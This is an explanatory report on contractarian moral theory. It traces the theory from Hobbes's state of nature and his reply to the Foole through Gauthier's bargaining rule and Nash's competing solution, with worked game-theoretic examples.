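# Contractarianism: morality as rules justified by mutual self-interest

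## What contractarianism claims and the tools it uses

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are justified because self-interested agents would each gain by agreeing to and following them. On this view, a rule against theft binds a person because she does better when everyone refrains from stealing than when everyone steals, and she has reason to refrain as long as the others do. The argument does not rely on divine command or an ideal of what a human being should become.

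An ancient version of the idea appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells Socrates that most people think of morality as a compromise. They think it would be best to wrong others and get away with it, and worst to be wronged with no redress. Since hardly anyone is strong enough to count on the first, people agree to rule out both. Glaucon then imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and predicts that a moral man and an immoral man would use it in the same way. In the book *Contractarianism* (2020), Moehler considers this common opinion the closest ancient counterpart of the modern theory. The modern theory starts with the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) presented moral rules as the way out of a war of all against all. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the view its most exact form in the 1980s, and Jan Narveson, of the University of Waterloo,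 derived a libertarian morality from it.

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) defined a rational morality as a set of constraints on the pursuit of one's own ends that people intent on pursuing those ends would find it rational to accept and comply with. He was building on the philosopher Kurt Baier's remark that morality exists to overrule self-interest in cases where everyone would be harmed if everyone followed their own interest. Gauthier thought this might well be false as a description of the moralities people actually hold. He expected truth-telling, promise-keeping and gratitude to survive the test of agreement, but he was prepared for other parts of traditional morality to fail it.

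In *Social Contract*, Narveson (2016) defends agreement as the test of moral rules by observing that the rules apply to everyone, but only individuals reason, and their interests differ. Each person therefore needs a reason to accept a rule, and a reason that persuades one person may not persuade another.

### What kind of contract

Philosophers also use "contractarianism" for a political theory on which the state's authority rests on the consent of the governed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes this from the moral theory and notes that one can accept either without the other, although most contemporary contractarians accept both. This report covers the moral theory, which bears on why anyone should keep a promise that no court will hear about, whereas the political theory bears on why anyone should obey a tax law.

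A contract can also either explain an arrangement or justify it. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills use it to explain male dominance and white supremacy, respectively, as the result of largely tacit agreements among the people who benefited, and both condemn what they describe. Hobbes, Gauthier and Narveson use the contract mainly to justify, which raises objections that the explanatory use avoids. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that our ancestors' consent does not bind us. Theorists can appeal instead to a hypothetical contract that rational people would sign, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement.

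The usual reply to Dworkin gives up the idea that the agreement itself binds people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Narveson and others treat agreement as a test of what reasons people already have. A person has reason to accept a rule because she gains from living under it, and imagining the negotiation is a way of finding out which rules offer such a gain to everyone. That seems a fair answer to Dworkin, but the whole theory then depends on showing that real people, who never agreed to anything, do gain by complying.

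Contractualism, a Kantian relative of contractarianism with a confusingly similar name, holds that moral rules must be justifiable to each person as someone owed respect, whatever that person's bargaining power. Its best-known defenders, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, start from the moral equality of persons, whereas contractarians try to derive moral rules from non-moral premises.

### Interests in the self and interests of the self

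Those premises include the instrumental conception of rationality, on which acting rationally means choosing whatever best satisfies one's own preferences. On this view, people use reason to find means to their ends, but not to judge the ends themselves. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) adds that the preferences must be considered ones, which rest on adequate experience and reflection and show in a person's attitudes as well as in behaviour. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes while sincerely wishing to stop does not yet have a considered preference about smoking, because the person's behaviour and attitude conflict.

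Economists call the measure of such preferences utility. In his lectures Gauthier compares it with temperature, where the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary, but the differences between readings are meaningful once both are fixed. Each person has a separate scale. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, but we can't use the theory to tell whose disappointment is greater.

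Contractarians usually use "self-interest" to mean the pursuit of one's own ends, which may be generous, so the theory does not assume that people are selfish. Gauthier separates interests *in* the self from interests *of* the self. An interest in the self is about oneself, such as an interest in one's own comfort, income or good name. An interest of the self is any interest a person holds, whatever it is about. A nurse's wish that her patients recover is as much an interest of hers as her wish for a pay rise. Instrumental rationality requires only interests of the self.

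Individual contractarians add different assumptions about motive. According to Moehler, Hobbes thought self-interest was the dominant human motive but not the only one. Gauthier assumes non-tuism, meaning that bargainers take no interest in the interests of those they bargain with. They need not be egoists, since a father might haggle over his wages for his children's sake. Moehler allows spite and envy in order to model the worst conflicts, and excludes only goodwill towards one's opponent.

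Even unselfish people face the problem that morality is supposed to solve. Suppose two relief charities, run by entirely unselfish directors, compete for the same donors. Each raises more for its own cause by advertising, whatever the other does, but if both advertise, their campaigns largely cancel out and both causes get less than if neither had spent the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, can each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally.

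### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The charities are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form 100 times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game easier to follow.

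In Gauthier's version, the prisoners are Jack and Zack. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the confessor gets the minimum sentence and the silent one gets the maximum. If both confess, both get heavy sentences, and if neither does, both get light ones. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. Each man's payoffs are on his own scale, where 1 is his best outcome and 0 is his worst. Jack's payoff comes first in each cell below.

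| | Zack cooperates | Zack defects |
|---|---|---|
| Jack cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Jack defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Jack does not know what Zack will do, but he does better by defecting either way. If Zack cooperates, Jack gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If Zack defects, Jack gets 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Zack faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 1/3. If both had cooperated, each would have got 2/3.

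The table shows that Jack and Zack do badly as a pair, but not that Jack did badly given what Zack chose. Had Jack alone acted otherwise, he would have got 0. Gauthier therefore warns in the lectures against concluding that defecting was irrational, even though he wants to reach a similar conclusion himself. Inferring "I was wrong to do it" from "we all lose by this" is a fallacy, and it is common in popular moral argument. A contractarian who wants to persuade Jack has to find a reason for Jack himself to cooperate.

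The same structure appears in larger groups. Gauthier adapts an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin, in which ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If all ten pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5, a net gain of $5. But each person's own $5 brings them only $1 of benefit, so paying leaves them $4 worse off than not paying, however many others pay. So nobody pays, and everyone misses out on the $5 gain. Pollution and overgrazed commons have the same structure, as does funding any government that relies on voluntary tax.

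### Where agreement has room to work

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both men prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes in the table are, including the two in which one man gets everything and the other nothing, because Pareto-optimality excludes waste but does not measure fairness.

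The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is 1/3 for each, because without an agreement both defect. Contractarians measure the gains from agreement from this point, so mutual cooperation is worth a further 1/3 to each man. Zack would never agree to an outcome in which only he keeps silent, because he would get 0, which is less than the 1/3 he gets without an agreement.

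A dilemma of this kind arises only under certain conditions, which Rawls, following Hume, called the circumstances of justice. Goods must be moderately scarce, since people who had all they wanted would have nothing to quarrel over. Cooperation must bring gains, or nobody would have a motive to agree. And the parties must be roughly equal in power, or the strong could simply take what they wanted. Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Gauthier adds that a perfectly competitive market would need no moral constraint, because each person's pursuit of gain would already lead to a Pareto-optimal result, but few real dealings come close to such a market.

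The argument depends more on these conditions than on the mathematics. Moehler, in a later article also called *Contractarianism*, argues that rational choice theory yields moral conclusions only once someone has described who the parties are, what they want and what happens if they fail to agree. Moehler therefore finds it misleading for Gauthier to write of deriving morality from the non-moral premises of rational choice.

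### Which terms, and why keep them

Every version of the theory has to answer two questions. The first is what terms the parties would agree to. With only the four outcomes in the table, the answer is mutual cooperation, the only outcome that is both Pareto-optimal and better for each man than the disagreement point. Most real situations offer more options. Suppose Jack and Zack can draw lots beforehand, with a 3/4 chance that both will keep silent and a 1/4 chance that only Zack will. Jack can then expect 3/4 and Zack 1/2. Both do better than the 1/3 they would get at the disagreement point, and no other arrangement would improve one man's prospects without worsening the other's. The reverse lottery, which favours Zack to the same degree, is also Pareto-optimal. Both men gain from either lottery and from plain mutual silence, so the theory needs a further criterion to choose among the three.

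The answer also changes with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. If Jack can use a threat to cut Zack's share without a deal from 1/3 to 1/6, Zack gains by accepting a lottery that gives Jack 7/8 and Zack 1/4, which he would have refused before. Rawls objected that a morality built on such bargains would give to each according to his threat advantage. But if the contractarian appeals to a moral rule to block the threat, that rule did not come from the agreement, and it becomes hard to say what the agreement is for. Contractarians usually answer that terms extracted by force do not last, so stable cooperation requires a fair starting point. This is plausible when the victim can expect the pressure to lift one day, but it looks weak when the pressure is permanent.

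The other question is why anyone should keep the terms once they are settled. Agreeing to them does not change the payoffs in the table. If Jack expects Zack to keep his word, Jack still gets 1 by breaking his own and 2/3 by keeping it. One remedy is to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1/2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice for each man whatever the other did, and Hobbes's sovereign works on roughly this principle. But enforcement takes resources, and a person who cooperates only because of the penalty is still choosing whatever has the highest payoff at each moment. Gauthier calls such a penalty an external constraint. He understands a moral constraint as internal, meaning that it changes how a person chooses among her options without changing the options or their payoffs.

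For years David Gauthier thought no argument from advantage could support a moral constraint on self-interest. In 1967 he wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By 1983 he had decided he was wrong, and that a person does better by being disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, even when cheating them would pay.

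## Hobbes: rules as the way out of war

Hobbes had worked on the same problem more than three centuries earlier. In chapters 13 to 17 of *Leviathan*, he argued that people should keep their agreements for the sake of their own survival, even when breaking one looks profitable. He had lived through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he wanted principles for building a state that would not fall apart from within, and he thought almost any government was better than civil war.

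Hobbes starts from the state of nature, a condition without government in which people decide for themselves what they need and how to get it. He argues that this condition would be a war, then works out which rules would end it and what would make people keep them.

### From equality to war

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, begins by arguing that people are roughly equal in power, so even the strongest person is vulnerable. This argument doesn't cover parties too weak to threaten anyone, which becomes a problem later. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in practical wisdom, and he takes it as a sign of this that everyone is content with their own share. Because people have similar abilities, they have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

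Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel. The first is competition. Someone who plants a field and builds a house on good land can expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty. The new owners then face the same danger from the next group.

The second cause of conflict is distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. If anyone might attack, the safest course is to strike first and subdue as many people as possible. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would happily stay within modest bounds, but they cannot hold out for long by defence alone, so they have to expand their power too.

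The third cause is glory. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" if they take it as a slight.

Hobbes's argument relies mainly on distrust and does not require everyone to be greedy or cruel. A few aggressors are enough if nobody can tell who they are, because then everyone has a reason to arm, and a neighbour's weapons look the same whether she means to attack or to defend herself.

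Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, even if no battle takes place. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Much of the damage comes from the uncertainty. Nobody farms, builds or trades if someone else will probably take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is no property or injustice in this condition, because there is no common power to make laws.

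Hobbes did not believe the whole world had ever lived like this at once. His examples were civil wars, kings who keep forts and spies on their borders, and, much less credibly, the peoples of America. He answered readers who thought he was slandering humanity by pointing out that they lock their chests at home, even with laws and officers to protect them.

### Three rules for getting out

Fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one all incline people towards peace. They then use reason to work out the terms of peace, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person from doing what would destroy her life or take away the means of preserving it.

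The first law is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. In the state of nature people have a right to anything they judge necessary for survival, "even to one another's body", and nobody is safe while everyone keeps that right. So the second law is to give up as much of this right as others will, and to be content with as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. The law applies only when others do the same, because anyone who disarmed alone would become prey.

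The third law, in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, is to keep covenants. A covenant is an agreement that at least one party has yet to carry out, such as a loan or a promise of future help. Without the third law the second achieves nothing, because people would give up their liberty in words and take it back when it suited them. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant. He adds further laws, such as those requiring gratitude, forgiveness and fair arbitration, and condenses them all into a version of the golden rule.

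Hobbes's laws of nature always oblige people to want them to take effect, but oblige people to act on them only when it is safe. Someone who kept every promise among people who kept none would bring about her own ruin, which is what the laws exist to prevent. Hobbes calls them "conclusions, or theorems" about what keeps people alive, and says they are properly called laws only if one takes them as the commands of God. Contractarians took over his idea that moral rules are findings about how people with separate interests can live together.

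### The Foole

Hobbes then has a character he calls the Foole raise an objection. The Foole reasons that everyone is responsible for their own survival and contentment, so it cannot be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits the person who breaks it. He accepts that people call this injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable, especially when the gain is large enough to put him beyond punishment, as when an heir kills a king to take the crown.

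Hobbes first narrows the question. He leaves out promises in the state of nature that neither side can rely on, because they do not bind anyone. The hard case arises when the other party has already performed, or when some power can enforce the deal. The Foole has what he wanted and now has to decide whether to keep his side of the deal.

Hobbes first replies that a lucky result does not make a choice reasonable. A man who bets his house on a horse and wins has still made a bad bet. Hobbes then argues that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies, and that allies expect each other to keep their word. Someone who breaks a covenant, and so declares that he thinks doing so is reasonable, can join a protective society and stay in it only "by the error of them that receive him". He cannot count on that error, and if the others notice it and throw him out, he dies. Hobbes adds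 that a successful usurper teaches everyone else to do the same to him.

According to *Reason and Justice* (2023), commentators have found this answer surprisingly vague. One difficulty is the word "declareth", since most people who break promises do not announce a policy of breaking them. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson 2015) describes a disagreement on this point. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes was mainly answering a Foole who states his view openly, and the reply is plausible against such a Foole. Peter Hayes objects that only a silent Foole is worth arguing with.

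### When future losses outweigh one gain

Game theory makes the reply more exact. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, takes Hobbes to mean that each covenant belongs to a long series of dealings, so a cheat must weigh one gain against all the cooperation he will lose. Hume later made a similar argument with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the one who gets help first gains nothing more that year by returning it. If they look only at this year's harvest, neither helps and both lose their crops.

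Suppose a farmer gains 4 from a day's help and loses 3 by giving a day's help in return. If he accepts help and returns it, he is 1 better off each year. If he accepts help and then stays at home, he gains 4 that year but nothing afterwards, because nobody helps him again. He does better to keep his word if he can expect more than four harvests, counting this one. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will last another year, he can expect ten harvests and gains 10 by keeping his word, compared with 4 by cheating. At 75 per cent the two choices are equal, and at 60 per cent he can expect only two and a half harvests, so he does better to cheat.

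In Vanderschraaf's general version, mutual performance is worth 1 per round and a person who cheats gets a one-time extra gain *g*. Keeping covenants is then more beneficial than cheating when the expected number of rounds is greater than 1 + *g*. This holds only if other people keep their covenants with those who have not cheated and refuse to perform for those who have.

Vanderschraaf concludes that whether Hobbes refuted the Foole depends on the society. If everyone else cheats, the Foole should cheat too. If everyone else performs no matter what, he can exploit them indefinitely. Some stable patterns of behaviour even let one party cheat another some of the time. Hobbes's argument requires people who reward good faith and punish bad faith, and he does not explain why the Foole should expect to live among them. So the argument from repeated dealings shows that keeping covenants can be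 rational, which is weaker than Hobbes's claim that breaking them is against reason.

Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms raised a further problem about how the series ends. If everyone knows that nobody will ever make more than a million covenants, rational parties will cheat in the last possible one because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to keep the one before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier covenant, back to the first. The argument works only if people share the knowledge of where the series must end. Real people rarely do, so the problem is less serious in practice than in theory, but cooperation still depends partly on their lacking that shared knowledge.

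### Breaches that nobody discovers

The farmers' example also assumes that everyone learns of a breach. Suppose a farmer deals with a different neighbour each year, and others find out about his cheating only some of the time. He cheats every year until someone exposes him, and after that nobody helps him. With the same 90 per cent chance of another year, an honest farmer can still expect 10. The cheat can expect about 7 if each breach has a one in two chance of exposure, about 12 if the chance is one in four, and 40 if nobody ever finds him out.

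In Kavka's general version of the objection, right reason favours breaking a covenant if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough. Hobbes's best answer is that expulsion from an alliance during a war means death, and few gains are worth even a small risk of that. But this answer weakens as society gets safer, since someone who uses a stolen credit card number today risks much less than her life.

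Robson tries to strengthen the reply by adding that cheating causes guilt, which is worst after the first few breaches. If the Foole's conscience then dulls, he cheats more often and is more likely to get caught. He may also come to assume that everyone else is as untrustworthy as he is, which is a miserable way to live. Robson thinks these harms make secret cheating irrational for more people than Hobbes's own argument covers. That seems right for people who already have a conscience, but the argument gives no reason to a person without one. Robson also accepts that the reply is weaker for a Foole with three months to live, who can cheat once and die before facing the consequences.

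Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole is even harder to answer. He has the ring of invisibility from Plato's *Republic*, which in this version also lets him pass for someone else, so he can make a covenant under a false identity and vanish when his turn comes to perform. Vanderschraaf replies that the Foole's power might not last, or that after enough unexplained breaches people might stop performing for anyone, which would hurt him too. Neither reply applies to someone who cheats rarely and keeps his secret permanently, and Hobbes has given such a person no reason to keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it.

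### Why Hobbes adds a sovereign

In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that the laws of nature need an enforcer, because they conflict with the passions that make people partial, proud and vengeful, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In chapter 14 he had already considered whether people might keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it. He decided that such people were too rare to rely on, and that the passion to rely on is fear.

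So each person agrees with every other to authorise one ruler or assembly and to give up her right to govern herself, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign then punishes those who break agreements heavily enough that doing so is no longer in anyone's interest. In the state of nature, whoever keeps her side of an agreement first puts herself at the mercy of an enemy, but under a sovereign she can trust the other side to follow.

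By adding the sovereign, Hobbes concedes that his reply to the Foole is not enough. If it were, people who understood it would keep their covenants without a ruler, and Hobbes observes that a multitude able to do that would need no government. Reason recommends the rule, but the sovereign's threat makes people follow it. That threat works only where the sovereign can see, so the Foole can still ask why he should keep a covenant when nobody is watching. Gauthier instead looked for a remedy in the agent's own disposition to cooperate.

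Hobbes argues that the sovereign's power must be absolute, since any limit would start a dispute over who decides when the ruler has crossed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that if the starting point is bad enough, a contractarian argument can justify totalitarian rule. Hobbes did leave subjects a right to resist when their lives are in danger, and their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. His contemporary Bishop Bramhall complained that this made *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism.

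### Hampton's dilemma

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), the philosopher Jean Hampton asked how people who cannot cooperate in the state of nature could cooperate to leave it. Either passions such as greed and fear cause the war, or reason does. If passions cause it, people will still have them after making the contract and will break it. If reason causes it, because each party sees that they do better by defecting whatever the others do, the same reasoning will lead them to break the contract.

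Repeated dealings partly solve the second half of the dilemma. The same rational farmer cheats when there is a 60 per cent chance of another harvest and keeps his word when the chance is 90 per cent. Future dealings are less likely in war than in peace, so it can be rational to break an agreement in war and keep it in peace. Fear similarly drives people to strike first when there is no sovereign and to obey when there is one. This explains how a peace could last once it existed, but not how people at war could start one.

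Hampton herself proposed that shortsightedness causes the war. Some people fail to see the long-term benefits of cooperation or do not care about them, and the rest do not cooperate either, for fear of meeting such people. She argued that setting up a sovereign is an easier problem than keeping covenants in the state of nature. Everyone would like to be the ruler but prefers some ruler to none, much as two friends may disagree about where to eat and still prefer eating together. They might choose a ruler by repeated ballots. Once a ruler is in place, each person fears the combined strength of the ruler and the others, so submitting is the best choice even for the shortsighted.

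In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger objects that shortsighted people could not carry this out. They would keep voting for themselves, because changing their votes means thinking ahead to the next ballot. A ruler also needs police, and each person would rather leave that dangerous work to others. So the far-sighted would have to set up the sovereign and force the rest to submit, which looks more like conquest than agreement. There must also be enough shortsighted people to cause a war, but few enough for the others to control. Hampton's account may still work for some mixtures of shortsighted and far-sighted people, but it no longer shows that everyone in the state of nature would agree to a sovereign.

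### Was Hobbes an egoist?

These problems are most pressing if Hobbes thought that self-interest was the only source of reasons. He writes that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. Most scholars now reject the older reading of this claim, that people can be motivated only by their own good. The current dispute is about what Hobbes thought people have reason to do. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, distinguishes the main positions.

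Suppose a borrower owes money to a man who has just died, and nobody else knows about the loan. According to Thomas Nagel, Hobbes was an egoist about acts, so the borrower has reason to repay only if this repayment serves her interests, including her long-term ones. Kavka and Gauthier read him as an egoist about rules. On their reading, she should follow whichever rules would serve her best over a lifetime, and "keep your covenants" may be one of them even if this repayment leaves her worse off. This fits Hobbes's interest in general policies, but it raises the Foole's question again. If the rule is only a means to her own good, it is hard to see why she should follow it when she knows that doing so won't serve that end.

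S. A. Lloyd, a student of Rawls, rejects both readings. She takes Hobbes's central principle to be that people act against reason when they do something they would judge unjustified if another person did it. The borrower should repay because she would condemn someone else who kept the money. Lloyd also thinks that the laws of nature serve the common good and can require people to act against their own interests. Her reading brings Hobbes close to contractualism.

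Worsnip argues for a position in between. In the state of nature people have only self-interested reasons, including one to make covenants. Once they have made a covenant and can expect others to comply, they are obligated to keep it whether or not doing so benefits them. The borrower owes the money because she agreed to repay it. Worsnip cites Hobbes's statement that the laws of nature become actual laws only when a commonwealth exists. He leaves open how an agreement made for selfish reasons could create an obligation that is not selfish, and allows that Hobbes may have had no answer.

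Hobbes defines the laws of nature by their effect on the agent's own survival, which favours the egoist readings, but he also complains that people follow their own interests in ignorance of right and wrong, which counts against those readings. Contractarians who want to derive morality from self-interest can use his argument without settling what he believed. Moehler, whose theory starts from Hobbesian assumptions, requires moral principles to work even in the worst case, where people behave like the Foole and cheat whenever they expect to gain.

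## Gauthier on the terms: what rational bargainers would agree to

Hobbes's laws of nature require people to stop fighting and keep their covenants, but give little guidance on how to divide what they produce together. Gauthier tried to derive an exact rule for this division from the reasoning of the people who have to share. He first looked for dealings that need no such rule, and found them in an idealised market.

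### A market that needs no morality

Adam Smith wrote that people who seek only their own gain often benefit society too, as if an invisible hand led them. Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, calls morality a Visible Foot, which kicks people into line where the invisible hand fails to guide them. He argues that people in a perfectly competitive market would not need morality.

A perfect market has to meet demanding conditions. Each person owns her labour and goods and may use them as she pleases. All goods are private, so if one person eats a loaf, nobody else can. Traders are indifferent to the interests of the people they trade with, and nothing they make or consume affects a bystander. Everyone knows the technology and the prices, and no single trader can change a price. Economists can prove that once people have made all the trades they want under these conditions, the result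 is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The traders each do the best they can given what the others do, just as Jack and Zack do, but they avoid the mutual loss that Jack and Zack suffer.

An efficient outcome might still be unfair, so Gauthier also argues that the market favours nobody. He compares a trader with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. Crusoe's talents limit what he can have, but nobody coerces him and he keeps everything he makes. A trader has the same freedom, because nobody can force terms on her, and her income equals the value her work adds to the total. Changing the outcome would mean taking from somebody a benefit she had earned. Gauthier concludes that the results of such a market are neither morally right nor wrong, given what people brought to it.

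Most real dealings affect bystanders. When a group of shipowners builds a lighthouse, other shipowners can steer by it without paying, and Gauthier calls them free-riders. He calls a factory owner who lets smoke drift over a town a parasite, because the owner makes the townspeople bear part of his costs. People therefore build too few lighthouses and make too much smoke. Gauthier holds that the need for morality arises from such market failures, since everyone could gain from agreed constraints on what each may do.

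Mullins (2017) argues in *Gauthier, Equilibrium, and the Emergence of Morality* that Gauthier uses two principles to identify the situations in which morality arises, one about strategic choice and one about markets, and wrongly treats them as equivalent. The two could lead to different conclusions about the same situation. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are not in a perfect market, but if both keep left, neither can do better, and they need no moral constraint to keep doing so.

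The argument also takes people's starting holdings for granted. If half the traders begin with stolen land, a perfect market will still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Gauthier accepts this and says market arrangements are fair only if they start from fair conditions.

Gauthier was less sure what to say about scarce talent. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky could fill arenas that were usually half empty, so he earned far more than it would have taken to get him to play. Economists call the extra income rent. Gretzky received it because nobody else could do what he did, which was an accident from his point of view. In 1982 Gauthier left the question of rent unresolved. In *Morals by Agreement* he counted rent among the gains from cooperation, which the parties divide by agreement.

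Mack (1992), in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, objects that rent also helps determine where people work. Suppose the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain would play for any city for $30,003, and fans in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport can all raise that much. If no city may offer more, something other than bidding has to decide where he plays, and that may not be his own choice.

### A rule for sharing the gains

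When people produce more together than they could apart, they have to decide how to divide the extra. Gauthier asks what they would agree to in an imagined negotiation, an approach he was already taking in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979). Rawls puts his parties behind a veil of ignorance, so they do not know who they are. Gauthier points out in *The Incompleat Egoist* that such people have no basis for bargaining, since nobody can tell her own interests from anyone else's, so one person could choose for all of them.

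Gauthier's bargainers know their abilities and what they want, but they meet before any social institutions exist, so nobody can bargain from inherited privilege. They are also equally good at bargaining. Lehning (1990) argues in *Right constraints?* that this last condition is ad hoc, because Gauthier lets other natural differences influence the result.

Each bargainer begins by claiming the most she could get without leaving anyone else worse off than with no agreement. The claims usually add up to more than there is, so somebody has to give way. Following the economist Frederik Zeuthen, Gauthier holds that the person who would be making the smaller concession should go first. To compare concessions between people, he measures each one as a proportion of what that person stood to gain:

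relative concession = (best possible payoff − payoff received) / (best possible payoff − disagreement payoff)

Relative concession is 0 for a person who gets everything she claimed and 1 for a person who gains nothing from the agreement. Using a ratio lets Gauthier avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. If we multiplied all of Jack's payoffs by ten, the top and bottom of his fraction would both grow tenfold and his relative concession would stay the same.

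Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome that minimizes the largest relative concession anyone makes. Braybrooke (1982), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, describes the same idea in terms of advantage. A person's relative advantage is her gain over the minimum that would induce her to cooperate, divided by the most she could have gained. This equals 1 minus her relative concession, so minimizing the largest relative concession is the same as maximizing the smallest relative advantage.

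Suppose two farmers, A and B, can together dig a well that yields ten loads of water. A could use all ten loads, but B's field is small and can use at most five. Neither can dig the well alone, so both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each load a farmer can use is worth the same to that farmer as the one before. A's best possible payoff is 10 and B's is 5. The table compares three ways of dividing the water.

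| A's share | B's share | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 25 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 16 |

Gauthier's rule gives A 6.67 loads and B 3.33. A gives up 3.33 of a possible 10 and B gives up 1.67 of a possible 5, so each concedes one third. Any other division of the ten loads would make one of them concede more than a third.

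The rule also settles the choice that Jack and Zack faced between mutual silence and a lottery that favours one of them. The most either can get without pushing the other below 1/3 is 5/6. If both keep silent, each gets 2/3 and has a relative concession of 1/3. The lottery gives Jack 3/4 and Zack 1/2, so Jack's relative concession is 1/6 and Zack's is 2/3. The largest relative concession is smaller under mutual silence, so the rule selects it.

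When two people divide a fixed amount, the rule usually leads to equal concessions, but with more people the concessions may be unequal. Suppose a third farmer, C, wants only to walk along the ditch, which takes nothing away from A and B. If C also had to concede one third, she would give up a third of her walks without benefiting anyone. Gauthier's rule limits only the largest concession, so C can have all her walks.

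But the rule assumes the partners are already fixed. If A needs only one helper and C has a field just like B's, B and C have reason to undercut each other, and B cannot hold out for 3.33 loads.

Even without a rival, B might complain that he did half the digging and got a third of the water. The rule gives A more because A could use more, regardless of who worked harder or needed it more. Braybrooke asks whether the inequalities that follow from people's different maximum claims are acceptable. Fishkin, in *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, argues that the rule does not define "essential justice", though Gauthier claims it does. B's complaint has some force as a point about fairness, but to answer Gauthier he would have to show that a rational person in his position could hold out for more.

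### Nash's different answer

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash had proposed another solution, which some researchers now suggest as a target for AI systems that serve several people. Nash multiplied the parties' gains over the disagreement point and chose the outcome with the largest product. In the farmers' case, that outcome gives each farmer five loads. This is all B can use, so he concedes nothing, while A concedes half.

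The two solutions differ over whether B's small field should matter. If B could use all ten loads, both solutions would give each person five. Once his limit falls to five, Gauthier's rule cuts his share to 3.33, because the best he could hope for has halved. Nash's solution still gives him five, because Nash assumed that removing options nobody would have chosen should not affect the choice, and B's limit removes only outcomes in which he gets more than five loads.

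Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected this assumption in 1975, because under Nash's solution a person can lose when her opportunities improve. Suppose two partners can get 0.75 each, and raising either one's payoff further would greatly reduce the other's. Nash's solution gives them 0.75 each. A new technique then raises the maximum the second partner can get for every positive amount the first gets, and allows an outcome where the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.7. Nash's solution now selects that outcome, which leaves the second partner worse off than before the improvement.

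Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that such an improvement never hurt the person whose opportunities have grown. Their solution gives each party the same proportion of her greatest possible gain, which comes to about 0.77 each in this example. For two people, it picks the same outcome as minimax relative concession.

Economists can support Nash's solution without assuming that bargainers care about proportions, which is an advantage of its own. They can model a negotiation as a series of offers and counter-offers in which delay leaves both sides slightly worse off. In such models, equally patient bargainers who can reply quickly reach something very close to Nash's division. By 1993 Gauthier had given up his own rule in favour of Nash's, although he later returned to a proportional one.

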